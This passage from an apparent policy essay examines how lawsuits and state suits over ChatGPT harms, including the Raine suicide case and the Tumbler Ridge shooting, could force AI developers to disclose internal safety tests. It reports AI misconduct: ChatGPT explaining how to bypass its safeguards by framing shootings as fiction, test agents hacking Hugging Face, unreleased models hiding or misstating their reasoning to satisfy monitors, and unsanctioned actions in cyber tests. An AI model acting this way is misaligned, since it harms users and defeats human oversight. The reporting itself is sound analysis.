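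OpenAI's lawyers stressed that AI development requires enormous computing power, and that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion, more than enough to pursue its mission. OpenAI won the verdict in May, but the outcome did not depend on whether its safety reviews were adequate. The sworn testimony is still evidence that OpenAI closed safety teams and that a model did not go through a review, but it includes little about what any safety test found.

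### The injury suits over ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They had found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and quoted them at length in the complaint, so they did not need discovery to show what the chatbot had told him. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

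A chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between, so the count is weak evidence that it was safe. His parents need the company's files to learn whether OpenAI's own tests had revealed the problem before he used the model, because the chats can't show that.

Many similar suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, filed four on October 14, 2026, after a dozen earlier ones. California's courts have grouped many of the similar suits into one proceeding, much like federal multidistrict litigation.

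### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people, six of them children, in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has said that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that she then opened another. Within two weeks of the shooting, The Wall Street Journal reported that employees had debated whether to alert the police about the first account. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted them.

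Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. The company has confirmed that it banned the killer's account, that the killer had a second account, and that it did not alert the police. The plaintiffs still have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to the killings and that OpenAI should have prevented them.

OpenAI and Altman asked the court to seal the shooter's chats. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that they had not given the specific, compelling reasons that sealing requires. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises how she dealt with their arguments:

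- OpenAI cited the Canadian police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy.
- It cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the province opposed sealing, and nobody there had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more that the motions had been pending.
- It cited a US law against disclosing users' electronic communications, but did not show that the law applies to ChatGPT.

She also noted that press coverage had already made many of the chats public. Mother Jones had reported in September that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical.

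Corley ordered the chats released on December 8, except for those giving "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons. The plaintiffs had asked for that exception. But she refused their request to black out possible sexual content involving a minor, because how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a troubled minor is central to the case.

Other judges could apply the same approach to a developer's safety tests. If a red-team transcript contained instructions for a weapon, a judge could redact the instructions and leave the rest, including the fact that the model had supplied them.

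The chats record what the product did, so they show little about what OpenAI's staff thought of the danger. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the company has asked a court there to review the order (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

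### The state suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with separate suits that have the same lawyers and many identical passages.

The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Their examples include ChatGPT assisting violence, failing to discourage suicide and giving dangerous medical advice. They also say the company rushed out models with too little testing and broke a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

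These are allegations, and the evidence that Bernard and Hendrix describe comes mostly from outside discovery. It includes whistleblowers' accounts, safeguards that are easy to get around, and OpenAI's statements. The states cite OpenAI's admission that its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Iowa brings a separate claim over that kind of testing. Because OpenAI announced the hack, the states don't have to prove that it happened, but they do have to prove that it broke the law. OpenAI said at the time that it was pausing some evaluations while it added monitoring and safeguards, as did Anthropic after a similar incident (Fortune (2026)).

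### How fast documents have come out

The table shows how many months passed from the event behind each suit to the suit's filing, and from the filing until the public could read the first internal company record. For Meta, the event is Haugen's leak in September 2021.

| Case | Event to suit | Suit to first public record |
|---|---|---|
| States v. Meta | 25 months | 1 month |
| New Mexico v. Meta | 27 months | 1–2 months |
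| Musk v. Altman | No single event | 21 months, to the safety testimony |
| Raine v. OpenAI | 4–5 months | No internal safety test reported after 15 months |
| Tumbler Ridge | 2–3 months | About 7 months, to the shooter's chats |
| Nine states v. OpenAI | No single event | No internal safety test reported after 2–6 months |

(Musk's suit is counted from his federal complaint in August 2024. Business records from the case came out before the trial.)

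The Meta documents appeared so soon after filing because the states had already spent about two years investigating. Attorneys general could also investigate an AI developer before suing, but this would produce documents early only if the developer answered their subpoenas properly, and California says OpenAI did not do so.

New Mexico's documents were two to four years old when the public read them. That delay is shorter than all five historical ones, except by the shortest counts for glyphosate. This is encouraging, but Meta may have older documents that nobody outside the company has seen. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers won't have the five to seven years that social media companies had to work out how to protect young users.

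The suits against OpenAI also began within months of the deaths, whereas DuPont's neighbours drank C8 for years without knowing they had a reason to sue. Chatbot conversations leave a transcript, which makes the harm much easier to trace but provides only part of the evidence a plaintiff needs.

### Models that nobody has bought

An injured user can sue over a model only after using it, but some of the most worrying findings may concern models that no customer has used. Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Sources said these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy human monitors.

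The report quotes no test results. It relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, some of them outside the companies, so it can't show how common these views are among the staff. But Anthropic's head of alignment expressed the same general concern publicly in September, writing that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed in its reply that it has stronger models internally.

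The public may want a developer not to sell a dangerous model, but then there will be no injured customer, the usual plaintiff, to sue. The developer could then keep its test results private for as long as it likes, even while its own staff use the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), for instance, reports that Anthropic's staff use an unreleased system called Model 2 "heavily" for coding and other work.

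Lawsuits offer one way to seek records about unreleased models. Mills reports that such models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack, and a hacking victim can sue and request the related records even without having been a customer. The Federal Trade Commission may also obtain some of these records by subpoena, but the public probably would not see them.

### What developers publish themselves

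Perhaps lawsuits have less to uncover at AI developers than they did at tobacco companies. AI developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results, and they sometimes announce findings that look bad for them, which is hard to imagine a cigarette maker doing in 1963. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, and Anthropic published a 186-page risk report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic described it in that report.

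Governments find some problems too. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests.

The general danger of AI is publicly known, and AI developers have disclosed some specific failures within weeks or months, which is a serious objection to any simple comparison with tobacco. But the developers still choose which tests to describe and how to measure the results, and even an accurate figure can mislead readers.

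The states suing Meta accused it of publishing reassuringly low figures for the share of views that broke its rules, while its own surveys found that many more users had recently seen something harmful. Both figures can be correct. If one post in 2,000 breaks the rules, a teenager who looks at 1,000 posts a week has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one that week. A system card that gives a low failure rate per conversation could mislead readers about heavy users in the same way, and outsiders would need the underlying data to check whether it did.

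Later plaintiffs can also use internal findings to contradict a developer's published statements. Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its model handled 99% of conversations about suicide safely, but its earlier internal test of long conversations found only 80%. A state that sues over the published claim can ask for every test on that subject, because those tests show whether the developer had reason to know the claim was misleading. The developer might answer that the card described only short conversations. A judge or jury would then have to decide whether an ordinary reader would have understood that.

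On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The obvious next step in the lawsuit is to request documents showing when it first learned this.

A lawsuit over a developer's statements about severe risks could force it to disclose its tests of whether its models could help people build weapons, which a suicide case cannot do. California's SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can enforce it without finding an injured person. To show that such a statement was false, the state would need the developer's own test results.

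The danger is that lawsuits will lead developers to disclose less. Within months of OpenAI disclosing the Hugging Face hack, eight states had cited the disclosure in their complaints, which gives lawyers a reason to make the next incident report shorter and vaguer. SB 53's publication requirement limits how much developers can withhold, but a vague summary is still much harder to prove false than a precise one.
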